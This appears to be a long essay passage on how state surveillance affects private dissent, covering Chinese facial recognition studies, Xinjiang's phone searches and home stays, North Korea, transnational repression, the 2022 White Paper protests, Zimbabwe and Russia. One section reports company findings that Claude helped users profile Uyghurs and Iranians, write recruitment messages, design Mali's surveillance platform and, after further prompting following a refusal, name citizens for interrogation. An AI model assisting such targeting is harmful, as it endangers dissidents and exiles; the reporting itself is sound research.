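Xu measured arrests and spending, not protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition reduced unrest itself. They used 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. The events included protests, public demands, and threats of actions such as boycotts. The team also searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 facial recognition companies.

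In the study, police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Comparing places with and without facial recognition would therefore make it look as if the technology caused unrest.

Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but is outside police control. Suppose protests are breaking out in several parts of China, and two prefectures both have weather that usually makes unrest more likely. If unrest increases less in the prefecture with more facial recognition, the technology may be the reason. The team used an algorithm to choose the best predictors of unrest from combinations of 18 weather measures and unrest elsewhere on the same day.

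In a prefecture with average purchases of facial recognition, a one-standard-deviation improvement in these conditions increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where past purchases were one standard deviation higher, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter smaller. When the measure combined purchases of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the increase fell from 0.91 to 0.34. Cameras alone had no such effect, perhaps because a recording poses little threat to protesters who cannot be identified from it.

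Unlike the weather, purchases of facial recognition were not random. Prefectures that bought more may have been better governed or more repressive in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested several such explanations. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services had no clear effect on unrest. Past unrest did not change the influence of the weather, and accounting for police hiring barely changed the result.

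These checks make the result more credible, but it is not very precise. It narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance in two of the four versions of the main analysis. Unrest was also uneven, with an average of 2.4 events per prefecture each quarter and a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few turbulent places may have had a large influence. In average weather, more facial recognition made almost no difference to unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

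A more recent conference paper on Chinese cities reports a similar pattern. Cities with more facial recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. In the most closely watched areas, cameras did reduce protests within 200 metres, though some protests may have moved to streets 200 to 400 metres away. Protesters can avoid a camera by walking that far, but this does not help them if software can identify them from footage taken on the way.

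All these contracts date from before governments could use language models to read messages in bulk. The results are therefore of little use for predicting what would happen if a government combined facial recognition with the monitoring of private conversations, which might let the police act before a protest began.

### Why informers and cameras might have different effects

If the original Polish finding is right, informers provoked protest while facial recognition reduced it. Hager and Krakowski think surveillance is most likely to provoke people when it is noticeable, intrusive and constant. They expect digital surveillance to cause less anger because it is harder to see. They also suggest people can escape it by staying offline, but that is no longer realistic in a city where cameras recognise faces and shops take payment by phone.

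The argument about suspicion is stronger. Świtoń went on hunger strike because his new companions thought he might be an informer. If they had been worried about digital monitoring instead, he would have had nothing to prove to them, and a public protest would only have given the police his name. Xu's student experiment fits this account, since informers damaged trust and the university's standing more than digital monitoring did.

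Poland also had an organisation that could turn anger into strikes. In 1981 about 26% of people in Upper Silesia belonged to Solidarity, whereas China does not allow independent trade unions. Facial recognition might have failed to stop strikes in Katowice that year, and a dense network of informers might work well in a Chinese city today. Only Xu's experiment compared the two methods in the same country at the same time, but it recorded what students said they would do, not whether they actually protested.

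The measurements are not comparable. Hager and Krakowski counted secret police officers and strikes, while Beraja and colleagues counted software contracts and measured how strongly unrest responded to the weather. It is also doubtful that informers and cameras have opposite effects on protest. The corrected Polish estimate is compatible with no effect, and a statistical comparison of dictatorships since the Second World War supports the more usual view that secret police reduce protest. Informers and cameras may both discourage protest, with informers doing more damage to trust.

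### Concealed dissent and absent dissent

Protest data record only what reporters, officials or activists could see. Three counties might each have had ten protests over unpaid wages last year and none this year, and a protest database would show the same numbers for all of them, even if the protests stopped for different reasons. In the first county, employers have paid the wages. In the second, workers are still owed money and complain about it to each other every night, but don't march because they expect the police to recognise them. In the third, workers are just as angry but no longer dare to mention it to each other.

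Offstage spaces survive in only one of the last two counties. This difference is crucial to Scott's argument, but none of the Chinese studies can distinguish between the two.

The weather method helps a little with the first county. Weather does not usually give people a new grievance, although floods and storms can. But if officials bought facial recognition and settled wage disputes at the same time, fewer people would have a reason to protest in any weather. Xu's finding that welfare spending grew more slowly under surveillance makes this less likely, though he studied an earlier system. Censorship could also hide unrest. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity, so censorship is probably not the whole explanation.

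Surveys are also hard to interpret when the people answering them are being watched. In *Keeping an Eye on the Villain*, Feng, Ma and colleagues studied Chinese cities from 2014 to 2019, using the earlier presence of local camera manufacturers to explain why some cities installed more cameras than others. Crime fell faster in cities with more cameras, and people there reported more satisfaction with the government. They may well have been grateful for safer streets, but they may also have been more careful about what they told interviewers, which would be preference falsification.

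Quieter acts are sometimes a better indication of dissent than protests. The value of Polish Saturday work reflected resistance that no newspaper would have reported. Lichter and colleagues used applications to leave East Germany as one sign of hostility to the regime, although applying was risky. Such records are scarce and do not show whether people had discussed their discontent with anyone.

If surveillance lapsed, protest would probably return quickly where people had only been hiding their dissent, and more slowly where they had stopped talking about it. It might not return at all where people no longer held the grievance. Researchers could compare these outcomes in Eastern Europe after 1989, but they cannot do so in China because its surveillance systems are still running.

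## Reports from states that tried to reach every private setting

Because protest records cannot show whether frightened people still complain to each other at home, researchers depend on people who have left a heavily monitored place, visitors who knew it before the monitoring began, and leaked police files and software. The fullest evidence of this kind comes from Xinjiang, a region of north-western China with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims.

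Surveillance in Xinjiang covers everyone. The Chinese government says that it is fighting terrorism there, and the region has suffered attacks, including a 2014 market bombing in its capital, Urumqi. In August 2017 the region's Communist Party secretary, Chen Quanguo, demanded a system with "no blind spots, no gaps, no blanks unfilled", according to Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). By the time of that report, the authorities were holding up to a million people in "political education" camps, according to estimates that the organisation considered credible.

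### Phones, checkpoints and a list of suspects

Police in Urumqi made residents install an app called Jingwang Weishi, which compared the files on their phones with a police list of about 50,000 recordings, videos and pictures. The app compared digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file's contents, so it recognised only exact copies of listed files. The search results were in a police database leaked to the US news site The Intercept. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) analysed nine months of these searches from 2017 and 2018. In that time, the app searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times and found listed files on about 1,400 of them, or one in 860.

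Some of the files showed beheadings, but 57% of the roughly 1,000 different files found were common religious material, such as readings from the Quran. Possessing or sharing such files could bring severe punishment. One Uyghur told Human Rights Watch about a 60-year-old cellmate who had sent his daughter a recording of a religious teaching, which she passed on to a friend. The father got six years in prison and the daughter three.

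The app made it dangerous for relatives to exchange recordings, but it could not interpret a complaint that somebody had just typed or spoken. It also flagged far too few phones to explain the scale of detention in Xinjiang.

A police data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform collected information from cameras, checkpoints, visitor records at housing estates, and devices that detect nearby phones and computers. Officials added personal details through an app, which also sent them orders to investigate people. Some checkpoints received alerts about people approaching them, so the system could restrict where a suspect travelled. This made it harder for people to meet away from home, even where nobody could overhear them.

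The platform also made it harder to avoid attention. Human Rights Watch hired a security company to reverse engineer the officials' app, and found that it treated 51 network tools as suspicious, including the encrypted messaging service WhatsApp. Encryption can hide what dissidents write elsewhere, but using it in Xinjiang could lead to a visit from an official. Officials had to investigate phones that had gone "off-grid" and people using a phone registered to somebody else. They were also supposed to notice residents who seldom socialised with neighbours or often avoided using their front door.

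Much of this software was simple. A typical rule was that officials should investigate anyone driving a car registered to someone else. Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system used more advanced analysis. Collecting data and answering alerts was exhausting, and one official described colleagues with "tired and reddened" eyes. The app also scored officials on their performance. Officials from ethnic minorities had particular reason to worry, because the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal as part of the campaign.

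Leaked material can mislead because it may be forged or incomplete, and because the leaker decides what outsiders see. The phone search records are unlikely to be forged, since the fingerprints matched lists that two other teams had extracted from working police apps. But the records do not show what the police did to the owners of the 1,400 phones. Human Rights Watch analyzed the officials' app without a password and never connected to the system's servers, so it learned what officials were supposed to do, but not how often they did it.

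A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture helps connect the software with the camps. About 10% were detained because they or a relative had downloaded or shared "violent and terrorist" files. Human Rights Watch (2020) concluded that the software had apparently flagged the people on the list and that officials had then decided what to do with them. Their policy was to detain everyone who "ought to be taken", so officials had little reason to worry about false positives.

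### Officials living in Uyghur homes

To learn what Uyghur families did at home, the Chinese authorities sent people to live with them. *Violent Paternalism* (Byler, 2018) describes three waves of visitors. About 200,000 Party members began long stays in Uyghur villages in 2014. Another 110,000 civil servants followed in 2016, many assigned to families with a member whom the police had imprisoned or killed. In 2017 the government extended the programme to more than a million civilians, mostly from the Han majority, who stayed for a week at a time. They called themselves "relatives" of their hosts.

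Chinese state media reported in November 2018 that 1.1 million officials had made 49 million visits to 1.69 million people in Xinjiang, or about 29 visits per person. There was one official for every 12 Turkic Muslims in the region. At that ratio, a country of 100 million would need about 8.5 million officials, roughly five times as many as it would need to match the Stasi. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of the visitors had other jobs and went to the villages for only part of the year.

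Visitors in Kashgar prefecture used a manual that advised them to get families to "let down their guard" by being warm, giving the children sweets and not lecturing at first. The checklist covered whether the family seemed flustered, avoided television or had religious objects on the walls. Visitors also had to tell their hosts that they had been monitoring the family's internet and phone communications, and that lying about religion was therefore pointless. Whether or not this was true, the claim used the family's fear of electronic surveillance to make them talk to the visitors.

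Visitors could also test a host who gave the right answers. They might offer a cigarette or beer, hold out a hand to someone of the opposite sex, or bring minced meat for dumplings and see whether anyone asked what kind it was. If the adults seemed to be hiding something, visitors were supposed to question the children. The results influenced who was sent to a camp.

Some hosts learned to act pleased with the officials in their homes. Zumrat Dawut, a Uyghur from Urumqi who fled in 2019, told ABC 17 News that four officials had lived in her home for ten days of every month for two years. A photograph shows them apparently enjoying dinner together. "We must pretend that we are happy," she said, explaining that the authorities would otherwise conclude that the family opposed the policy. In Scott's terms, the family had to keep up the public transcript even at their own dinner table.

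Byler also exchanged messages with the daughter of a Han manager who had to visit every household in a village. She said her father was not a spy and tried to protect the villagers' feelings. When Byler repeated this to Uyghur contacts, they laughed and said they would never trust such a man, but would act friendly because they were terrified he might report what they said. Their laughter is evidence of a hidden transcript, although people in contact with a foreign anthropologist may have been freer to speak than most villagers.

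### What relatives and friends still said

Dawut's visitors were away about twenty days a month, and the family could talk then if they trusted each other and did not suspect a listening device. Questioning the children made this harder, because a parent who complained about the visitors in front of a child had to worry about what the child might say the following week.

*One by One, My Friends Were Sent to the Camps*, a memoir by the Uyghur poet Tahir Hamut Izgil, describes a family drive from Urumqi to Turpan in May 2017. The family usually talked on long drives, but on this one they found it hard to discuss anything except the detentions. The car was therefore still an offstage space for them that spring, when the mass detentions had only recently reached Urumqi.

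A year later, other people seem to have stopped talking. Joanne Smith Finley of Newcastle University, who studies Uyghur identity and music, visited the region in 2018. She took the title of *‘Now We Don’t Talk Anymore’* from what a Uyghur told her on that trip. *Compelled Silence and Compelled Sound in the Uyghur Genocide* treats the remark, along with the way Uyghurs policed their own language, as an example of the silence that the campaign forced on them.

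The remark suggests that people no longer felt safe even among those they trusted, but it does not show how widespread the silence was. Confiding in a foreign scholar would also have been dangerous, because the authorities were suspicious of foreign links. People who went quiet when she arrived may have talked more after she left.

Exiles can speak more freely, but their testimony has other weaknesses. They are the people who managed to leave, their knowledge of life in Xinjiang becomes more dated every year, and some may hold back to protect relatives there. *Negative Eugenics, Sexual Violence and Involuntary Surveillance* (Byler, 2022) draws on 24 months of fieldwork since 2011 and interviews with about 200 Uyghur and Han people, so Byler could compare later accounts with how Uyghurs talked before the campaign. But nobody has been able to survey Uyghur families about what they say in private,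 and an honest survey there is hard to imagine.

### Which layer closed which space

No researcher has measured the effect of each layer separately. The table is an inference from how they worked.

| Layer | What it made unsafe | What it could still miss | Who did most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone-searching app | Sharing religious or political files | New conversations | Software, after police forced people to install it |
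| Cameras and checkpoints | Travelling to meet people | What they said when they met | Software to identify people, guards to stop them |
| Data platform | Encrypted apps, borrowed phones, keeping to oneself | Talk between people who aroused no suspicion | Software to raise alerts, officials to collect data and investigate |
| Home stays | Talk and worship within the family | Days without a visitor | Almost entirely people |

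Mass detention made all of these forms of monitoring more frightening. It also gave people a reason to distrust each other, since anyone the police questioned might have to talk about friends and relatives. Uyghur families had to fear years in a camp, whereas Xu's students feared a demerit on their record, so the families' silence is poor evidence of what effect the same cameras would have without the camps.

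The state restricted movement and communication at a distance mainly through software, but relied mostly on people to reach the household. A microphone in every home, with a language model to interpret the recordings, could in principle take over much of the visitors' listening. It could not offer someone a cigarette and watch for a flinch, though a camera might catch other signs of religious practice. There is no good evidence that Xinjiang had such a system in the years these sources describe.

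### Pei's case for organised labour

The political scientist Minxin Pei thinks that people also do most of the important surveillance work in the rest of China. In his book *The Sentinel State*, he attributes the system's strength less to facial recognition than to the Communist Party's ability to organise helpers in neighbourhoods, factories and villages. He estimated in an interview (Cheung 2024, *Minxin Pei*) that China had up to 15 million active informants, or about 1% of the population, which is close to the Stasi's share in East Germany.

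Pei studied the yearbooks in which Chinese local governments publish their achievements, and found that only about 3% of what the largest group of informants reported concerned political enemies. The rest was about problems in society more generally. The police also run their own spies. About 10% of these infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, according to a police gazette from Shaanxi province, while 40% watch places such as libraries and railway stations, and the rest pass on whatever they hear. These are official accounts of secret work, and the figures for police spies come from a single province.

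Pei says that technology is easier to evade than people. A mask can defeat facial recognition and aluminium foil can block a phone's signal, but nobody knows which colleague is an informer. His argument about informers is convincing, and it matches the effect on trust in Xu's student experiment. His examples of evasion are weaker, because many newer facial recognition systems can identify people in masks, and a phone that vanished from the network in Xinjiang could attract the police. Pei himself says that technology makes China's system far more powerful than the Stasi, since police in Shanghai can locate a visitor from Beijing who switches on a phone.

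Pei also estimates that surveillance programmes cover between 0.76% and 0.91% of China's population (11 to 13 million people). Outside Xinjiang and Tibet, the state has mostly concentrated on people it already considers a threat. Pei thinks the system cannot predict threats from anyone else and would be strained if the number of people to watch doubled. Language models weaken this argument because they can read the messages of another 12 million people at little cost, though sending officers to question those people would still take a lot of labour.

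Monitoring in Chinese cities usually combines people and software. In *Xi Jinping’s Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe how local governments divide neighbourhoods into grids, which Pei says contain about 1,000 people each. Workers patrol each grid and report problems through an app. By the end of 2016, 93% of China's urban communities and villages had adopted the system. One Beijing district recruited hundreds of couriers as volunteers who could watch for trouble while delivering parcels.

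The workers also distort what their superiors learn. Deng and colleagues write that local officials may exaggerate or invent minor problems, such as poor restaurant hygiene, to get credit for solving them. They may also leave out a serious protest that would make them look bad. A central government that depends on these reports could hear about many minor problems but learn little about political anger. Automatic collection avoids some of this distortion because it doesn't rely on people with careers to protect, but officials can still decide which alerts to pass on.

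Since 2017, the founder of a Chinese online chat group has been responsible for what its members post. Someone who sets up a group for old classmates therefore has a reason to stop them from criticising the government, even if no official ever reads their messages. It was also reasonable to fear that officials might read them, because in 2019 the security researcher Victor Gevers found a database of large numbers of archived private chats at state-owned China Telecom.

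### North Korea

North Korea has a long history of organised neighbourhood surveillance and relatively basic technology. Households belong to neighbourhood units called *inminban*, which usually have 20 to 40 families. The head of a unit keeps track of residents, reports on them to the authorities and may check at night for unregistered guests.

The government has added controls to phones. Most phones work only on a domestic network, and their software blocks files that the state has not approved. The software also takes screenshots that users can see listed but cannot delete. In 2025 the BBC examined a phone smuggled out of the country that took a screenshot every five minutes and stored it where the user could not open it. When the user typed a South Korean term of endearment, the phone replaced it with "comrade". An inspector can see what the owner of such a phone has been watching, but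 only by examining the phone.

In 2022 the researchers Martyn Williams and Niklaus Schiess described how two North Korean escapees had bypassed the file restrictions on their phones. People also still seem to complain in private. In a 2016 survey by Beyond Parallel, a project of the US think tank CSIS, 35 of 36 people living in North Korea said that people they knew complained or joked about the government in private. The sample was tiny, and people willing to answer a secret foreign survey are probably bolder than their neighbours. But their answers suggest that decades of informers and severe punishment had not stopped such talk among people who trusted each other.

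### The reach into exile

People who leave such a country may still be unable to speak freely, because governments can pursue them abroad. *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* (2025) cites Freedom House, a research organisation that recorded direct physical attacks and other coercion by 48 governments in 103 host countries between 2014 and 2024.

Threats to relatives can silence an exile without any physical contact. Uyghur Human Rights Project's *How China's transnational surveillance is isolating Uyghur families* describes Yusup, a man from Kashgar who lives in Turkey. He last spoke to his mother in 2018. The authorities detained her that year, and she spent six years in prison. Yusup does not know whether their conversation was the reason, and that uncertainty makes any later call seem dangerous, even if nobody is listening.

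Spyware can expose exiles' private conversations. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Silenced by Surveillance* describes how somebody infected the phone of Carine Kanimba, whose father, the dissident Paul Rusesabagina, was in prison in Rwanda, with the spyware Pegasus. A forensic examination found that it was probably active while she discussed his release with Belgium's foreign minister. She had kept talking because she did not know about the spyware. The immediate harm was that a hostile government may have learned her plans.

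Commercial language models have made some of this work easier. In 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts, apparently linked to China, that had used ChatGPT to debug and promote a tool for monitoring posts about protests in the West. Another user asked for help with a proposal to track the travel and police records of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. OpenAI could not confirm that the police ever used either system.

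Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user whose aims matched those of Chinese state security and who had collected conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels used by Uyghurs and others in Syria. Claude helped the user pick out people with money troubles, doubts about their cause or relatives still in Xinjiang. The user, who spoke no Arabic, then had Claude write messages to them in the Syrian dialect and translate their replies. The targets evidently answered, but Anthropic does not report that any agreed to become an informer.

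This resembles the infiltration Ball imagined, except that a person still directed the conversations. WhatsApp's encryption did not stop the user from collecting the groups' messages.

### What the commercial models did and did not achieve

In another Chinese case, one operator used Claude to do work that had previously needed several teams of analysts, compiling files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. The files included scandals and other possible leverage. Elsewhere in China, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens for interrogation or close monitoring. Anthropic does not say whether officials acted on the list.

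Two organisations linked to Iran's security forces used 16 Claude accounts. One claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, and its analysis of 155,216 tweets produced a list of 39 opposition accounts. The other built a browser extension that looked like a prayer-time guide but secretly collected users' identities from social networks. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but often helped write the software.

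The most ambitious project was in Mali, where one consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can recognise a speaker's voice on different phones, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings. The consultant also asked for it to be able to produce a file on any phone number without requiring a warrant. Mali's government deployed the system with models running on its own computers, so banning the consultant's account did not switch it off.

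The Malian platform was deployed, which makes it stronger evidence than a proposal, but Anthropic does not show how accurately it infers meetings or whether anyone has gone to prison because of it. A commercial vendor's system for profiling people in Iran and the Gulf was still a pilot, and Anthropic thinks its more than 255 fake social media accounts had not yet been used. The user who targeted Uyghurs in Syria also planned to bombard exiled Uyghur journalists with complaints and bots, but it is unclear whether this happened.

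Three researchers connected with Citizen Lab analysed these cases in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026). According to the summary in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), they argue that AI can now replace some of the linguists, analysts and engineers governments needed for repression abroad. In earlier interviews, they found that digital threats made exiles fearful and isolated and led some to give up activism. They also note that Anthropic's report does not show that any of this reconnaissance led to a physical attack.

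In these cases, Claude mostly replaced office work such as translating, programming and writing reports. TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target. For people whom governments already watch, cheaper analysis may still mean that somebody reads old group chat messages that had gone unread.

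Company reports can overstate or understate the problem. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, which are not typical, and publishing them advertises its vigilance. It can see what its users ask for but usually not what they do with the answers, and it sometimes has to guess who they are. It was confident that the Iranian units worked for the security forces, but had low confidence in its judgement that the user targeting Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. The reports also leave out anyone the company failed to catch and everyone who used a different model. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Klein said that some users had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards became too much trouble, and no company can monitor what they do on their own machines.

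## Reports of dissent that continued under digital monitoring

On the last weekend of November 2022, people in at least 39 Chinese cities held protests or vigils against "zero-Covid", the policy of using mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns to stamp out every outbreak. Some held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the White Paper protests their name. China already had street cameras, neighbourhood informers and facial recognition. These did not stop strangers in distant cities from protesting on the same weekend, although they helped the police find many of the protesters afterwards.

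### How strangers learned that others were angry

Up to 300 million people were living under some form of lockdown in the weeks before the Communist Party congress that October, according to Thornton's *The A4 Movement* (2023). They went online to order food, then began telling each other what was happening to them. A vast audience followed the worst cases, such as the death of a three-year-old boy in Lanzhou from carbon monoxide poisoning after his family could not get emergency care. Many readers already understood the grievance because they were under restrictions themselves.

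Days before the Chinese Communist Party's 2022 congress, a lone protester on a Beijing bridge hung banners that called for freedom, strikes and the removal of Xi Jinping. Police soon took them down, but the slogans reappeared in public toilets. People also sent them anonymously to subway passengers through AirDrop, an iPhone feature that passes files directly between nearby phones. The Beijing police ordered photocopy shops to register customers' real names, and an iPhone update let users accept files from everyone for only ten minutes at a time.

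On November 24, a fire killed at least ten people in an apartment building in Urumqi, Xinjiang, after more than a hundred days of lockdown there. Neighbours who were also in quarantine streamed the fire live. Thornton writes that somebody had welded the exits shut. Local officials denied this and blamed the victims' weak "self-rescue skills", which made people angrier.

Students held vigils the next day. At a college in Nanjing, where staff had allegedly removed posters about the victims, a woman stood holding a blank sheet of paper. The Nation's *The Twitter User Taking on the Chinese Government* reports that someone sent a photograph of a Nanjing student with such a sheet to "Teacher Li", a Chinese Twitter user. Teacher Li was Li Ying, a painter living in Milan. The Japan Times (2023) reports that people in China sent him photos, videos and other accounts, at times more than a dozen a second.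 China blocks Twitter, so his readers there needed a virtual private network (VPN), which avoids the block by sending traffic through a server elsewhere.

Protesters shared practical details through smaller channels. One in Beijing received a "secret clue" that read "11.27, 9:30, Urumqi office", giving the date, time and place of a protest, according to Inquirer's *Dating apps and Telegram*. Others communicated through Telegram groups for their city, through close friends, or through messages on dating apps, which they hoped the authorities watched less. In Shanghai, protesters used AirDrop to tell people nearby where the police were, according to an interview in Chuang's *Beyond the White Paper* (2023). AirDrop's ten-minute limit was already in force, but it matters less when people are on the same street.

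Much of the anger therefore spread in view of the censors, who could not delete posts fast enough to stop it. This is closer to Kuran's account of protest than to Scott's, since many people learned what others thought online rather than through years of talk among friends.

### Why blank paper worked

Protesters held blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for and police no slogan to quote. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this made the protests harder to suppress. Arresting someone for holding blank paper would also show that officials understood what it meant.

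The blank paper worked only because everyone could fill in the missing words, which could differ from person to person. Someone who wanted fewer Covid tests could stand beside someone who wanted Xi to resign, without either endorsing the other's demand. Protesters in Hong Kong had used the same tactic in 2020, and so had Russians who opposed the war in Ukraine.

According to an interview in Chuang, blank paper played a minor role in Shanghai, where the crowd numbered a few hundred for most of the day and perhaps a thousand at night. Other people resisted openly and had little use for an ambiguous symbol. Weeks earlier, hundreds of workers had climbed the fences of a locked-down Foxconn iPhone factory and walked home, some as far as 40 kilometres. In other places, crowds destroyed testing booths and barricades.

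### How the police traced the participants

Police in Beijing summoned some people the day after they had stopped briefly at a protest, though no officer had approached them there. Their lawyer, Shengsheng Wang, told DW that she suspected the police had used location data (*China fights lockdown protests by targeting smartphones*, 2022). Lokman Tsui of Citizen Lab explained that the police could ask a phone company which numbers had connected to a particular mast, and when. This method also picks up people who were only passing, but Tsui thought such errors hardly mattered if the aim was to intimidate protesters rather than convict them. Aiming to intimidate is one way to avoid the calibration dilemma, at least for a while.

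Police also searched phones on the street and in subway stations for VPNs, Signal and Telegram. After protesters in Guangzhou gave the police their identity numbers, several noticed outsiders trying to log in to their Telegram accounts. A man named Lin received two warning calls, and his father received a threatening one.

According to Thornton, the police then reconstructed detainees' WeChat contacts and made protesters sign blank arrest warrants, in effect a promise not to protest again. They detained some people a second time, many of them young women, and asked them about book clubs, feminist activities and sexual orientation. One of these women belonged to a WeChat group of twenty who gossiped, went to film festivals and met for dinner. The group was an ordinary offstage space of the kind Scott described, and the police exposed it while looking for "foreign forces" that may not have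 existed.

Surveillance did not prevent the protests, but it made punishment quick and widespread. Yaqiu Wang of Human Rights Watch expected some of those questioned never to demonstrate again and others to become "real activists". Some protesters had taken precautions borrowed from Hong Kong, such as switching off devices before leaving home, paying in cash and wearing masks. Many others had never protested before and did not know how to protect themselves.

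### Did the protests end zero-Covid?

On December 7, less than two weeks after the largest protests, the government abandoned most of the policy. The New York Times called this a victory for the protesters, but the government had been under pressure before the protests began. Foxconn's founder had written to the country's leaders to warn that China might lose its place as the "factory of the world". The property slump had cut local governments' income. The government had already announced a limited relaxation on November 11, almost two weeks before the fire.

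Local officials had reason not to ease restrictions, because by May 2022 the authorities had dismissed, demoted or otherwise disciplined more than 4,000 of them over outbreaks. When cases rose again in November, several cities went back into lockdown, so restrictions were tightening in practice while the government said it was easing them.

Thornton concludes that the protests were not the main cause of the reversal but "no doubt" affected its timing. The first claim seems right. An effect on timing is plausible, but "no doubt" is too strong, because infections were at a record high and might have forced the same decision in the same weeks. The best evidence that the protests had some influence is that Xi himself mentioned them on December 2, when he told the European Council's president that people were frustrated and indicated that controls would soon loosen.

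The protests showed that many people had been hiding their opposition to the strict measures. Chan (2023) goes further and argues that they debunked the myth of wide public support. But people also feared the virus, and some of the support for lockdowns was probably real. Ten days before the fire, a rumour that the city of Shijiazhuang would reopen caused panic, and parents kept their children home from school.

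### Coded phrases and the censors' response

The protests also produced new examples of disguised speech on Chinese platforms. On November 22, a WeChat account posted "Ten Questions" for the National Health Commission. The last was why the World Cup crowd in Qatar wore no masks, and whether those people lived "on the same planet as we do". The post gained more than 10,000 downloads, views and shares before censors removed it. Readers had begun to write about "the eleventh question", a joke predicting that the post would soon disappear, and censors blocked that phrase as well.

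A second code was sarcastic agreement. When police in Beijing warned a crowd not to call for an end to lockdowns, people chanted that they wanted more lockdowns and more tests. Online, users expressed contempt through exaggerated approval, filling posts with "good, good, good, good" or "yes, yes, yes, yes". Censors deleted material about the protests, but they could hardly block the word "good". They would have to recognise the sarcasm from its repetition or context, which language models now do much better than a list of banned words.

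An older example is "May 35th". May has 31 days, so the phrase means June 4, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. People adopted it because censors blocked the real date, and censors then blocked "May 35th" too.

Students at Tsinghua University in Beijing held up a more obscure symbol, an equation by the physicist Alexander Friedmann. Thornton gives two explanations. Friedmann's surname in Chinese sounds like "free man", and his equation describes an expanding universe, which could stand for a country opening up. A censor would have had trouble settling on one meaning if sympathetic observers could not.

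Codes like these mostly express a mood. Anyone who had read the news could post "good, good, good" without knowing anyone else who was posting it. Discontented people could learn from the posts that they had company, which matters in Kuran's theory, but not whom they could trust or where to meet. The message about the Urumqi office gave readers a place to meet and came through people they knew, though a police officer who saw it could have understood it easily. The twenty women in the WeChat group had a community based on dinners and films. A private code might strengthen such a group, but "the eleventh question" could not have created one.

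### How fear spreads through families and groups

*The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) draws on 32 interviews in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe with people who had experienced state surveillance or strongly suspected it. Most interviewees were opposition politicians, human rights defenders or journalists. *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* (Stevens, Fussey and colleagues) examines the Zimbabwean interviews more closely, including one with a state security agent.

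In Zimbabwe, labour is so cheap that the state often finds it easier to pay informers than to buy technology. Informers join WhatsApp groups and take screenshots, so encryption does not stop them. One interviewee's uncle shared a mock prayer about the former president with a group he trusted, and someone reported him to the police. The interviewee said the uncle would never have shared it in a pub or a church.

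Activists then came to fear being watched at home as well. Before one activist was abducted, agents had bribed the gardener. Another activist had a relationship with a man who never let her see his identity documents. When he phoned to ask whether she would attend a demonstration, she said no, but she went and saw him there. A third had begun to withdraw from relatives whose political views were unclear, and said that the suspicion of being watched had strained the relationship with a partner.

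This casts some doubt on the idea that monitoring will silence larger groups first and leave family talk alone. A known activist's relatives may be the easiest people to bribe, and the people the activist least wants to endanger.

Companies stopped working with one organisation after the state targeted it, and a Ugandan interviewee said that even embassies limited contact. A Zimbabwean activist said that they no longer organised big demonstrations, only small ones among trusted friends. If 1,000 people with the same grievance split into 100 such circles of ten, each person can still complain freely within their circle but cannot easily find out that the other 990 share it.

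Some people still voiced criticism indirectly. A well-known Zimbabwean said that about a third of their tweets came from people too frightened to post the material themselves. A Ugandan who used to criticise the government plainly on television now spoke "in parables".

The researchers chose people whom the state had probably targeted, so the interviews cannot show how common such fear is among ordinary citizens. Both governments also use violence against opponents, so nobody can separate fear of being watched from fear of torture. On the other hand, several people declined an interview or never replied, and they may have been more frightened than those who agreed.

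### Russia's second phones

The Russian government has tried to move private conversations onto an app it can monitor. By June 2026, it had blocked WhatsApp and Telegram and was promoting Max, a state-backed messenger. In July, mobile carriers agreed to stop charging for the data Max uses, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026).

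Many Russians have responded by splitting their online activity between phones. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes an interior designer in Moscow who switches on a VPN to chat with friends abroad on WhatsApp. She switches it off to buy a train ticket, because the railway's website rejects VPN users, and then picks up a second phone to read messages from clients. Mikhail Komin of the think tank CEPA says many people keep one phone for state services, including Max, which tracks its users, and another for the VPN, according to a Ukrainian summary of his analysis, InternetUA's *Росіяни почали протестувати проти кремля, але не через війну* (2026).

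The Telegram ban provoked unauthorised protests across the country. The authorities searched and arrested organisers and broke up a youth movement for internet freedom. But they also postponed a charge for "foreign" internet traffic until the autumn, which would have covered most VPN use. They indefinitely postponed a compulsory register of every device's identification number, which Komin sees as an attempt to stop people carrying a second phone.

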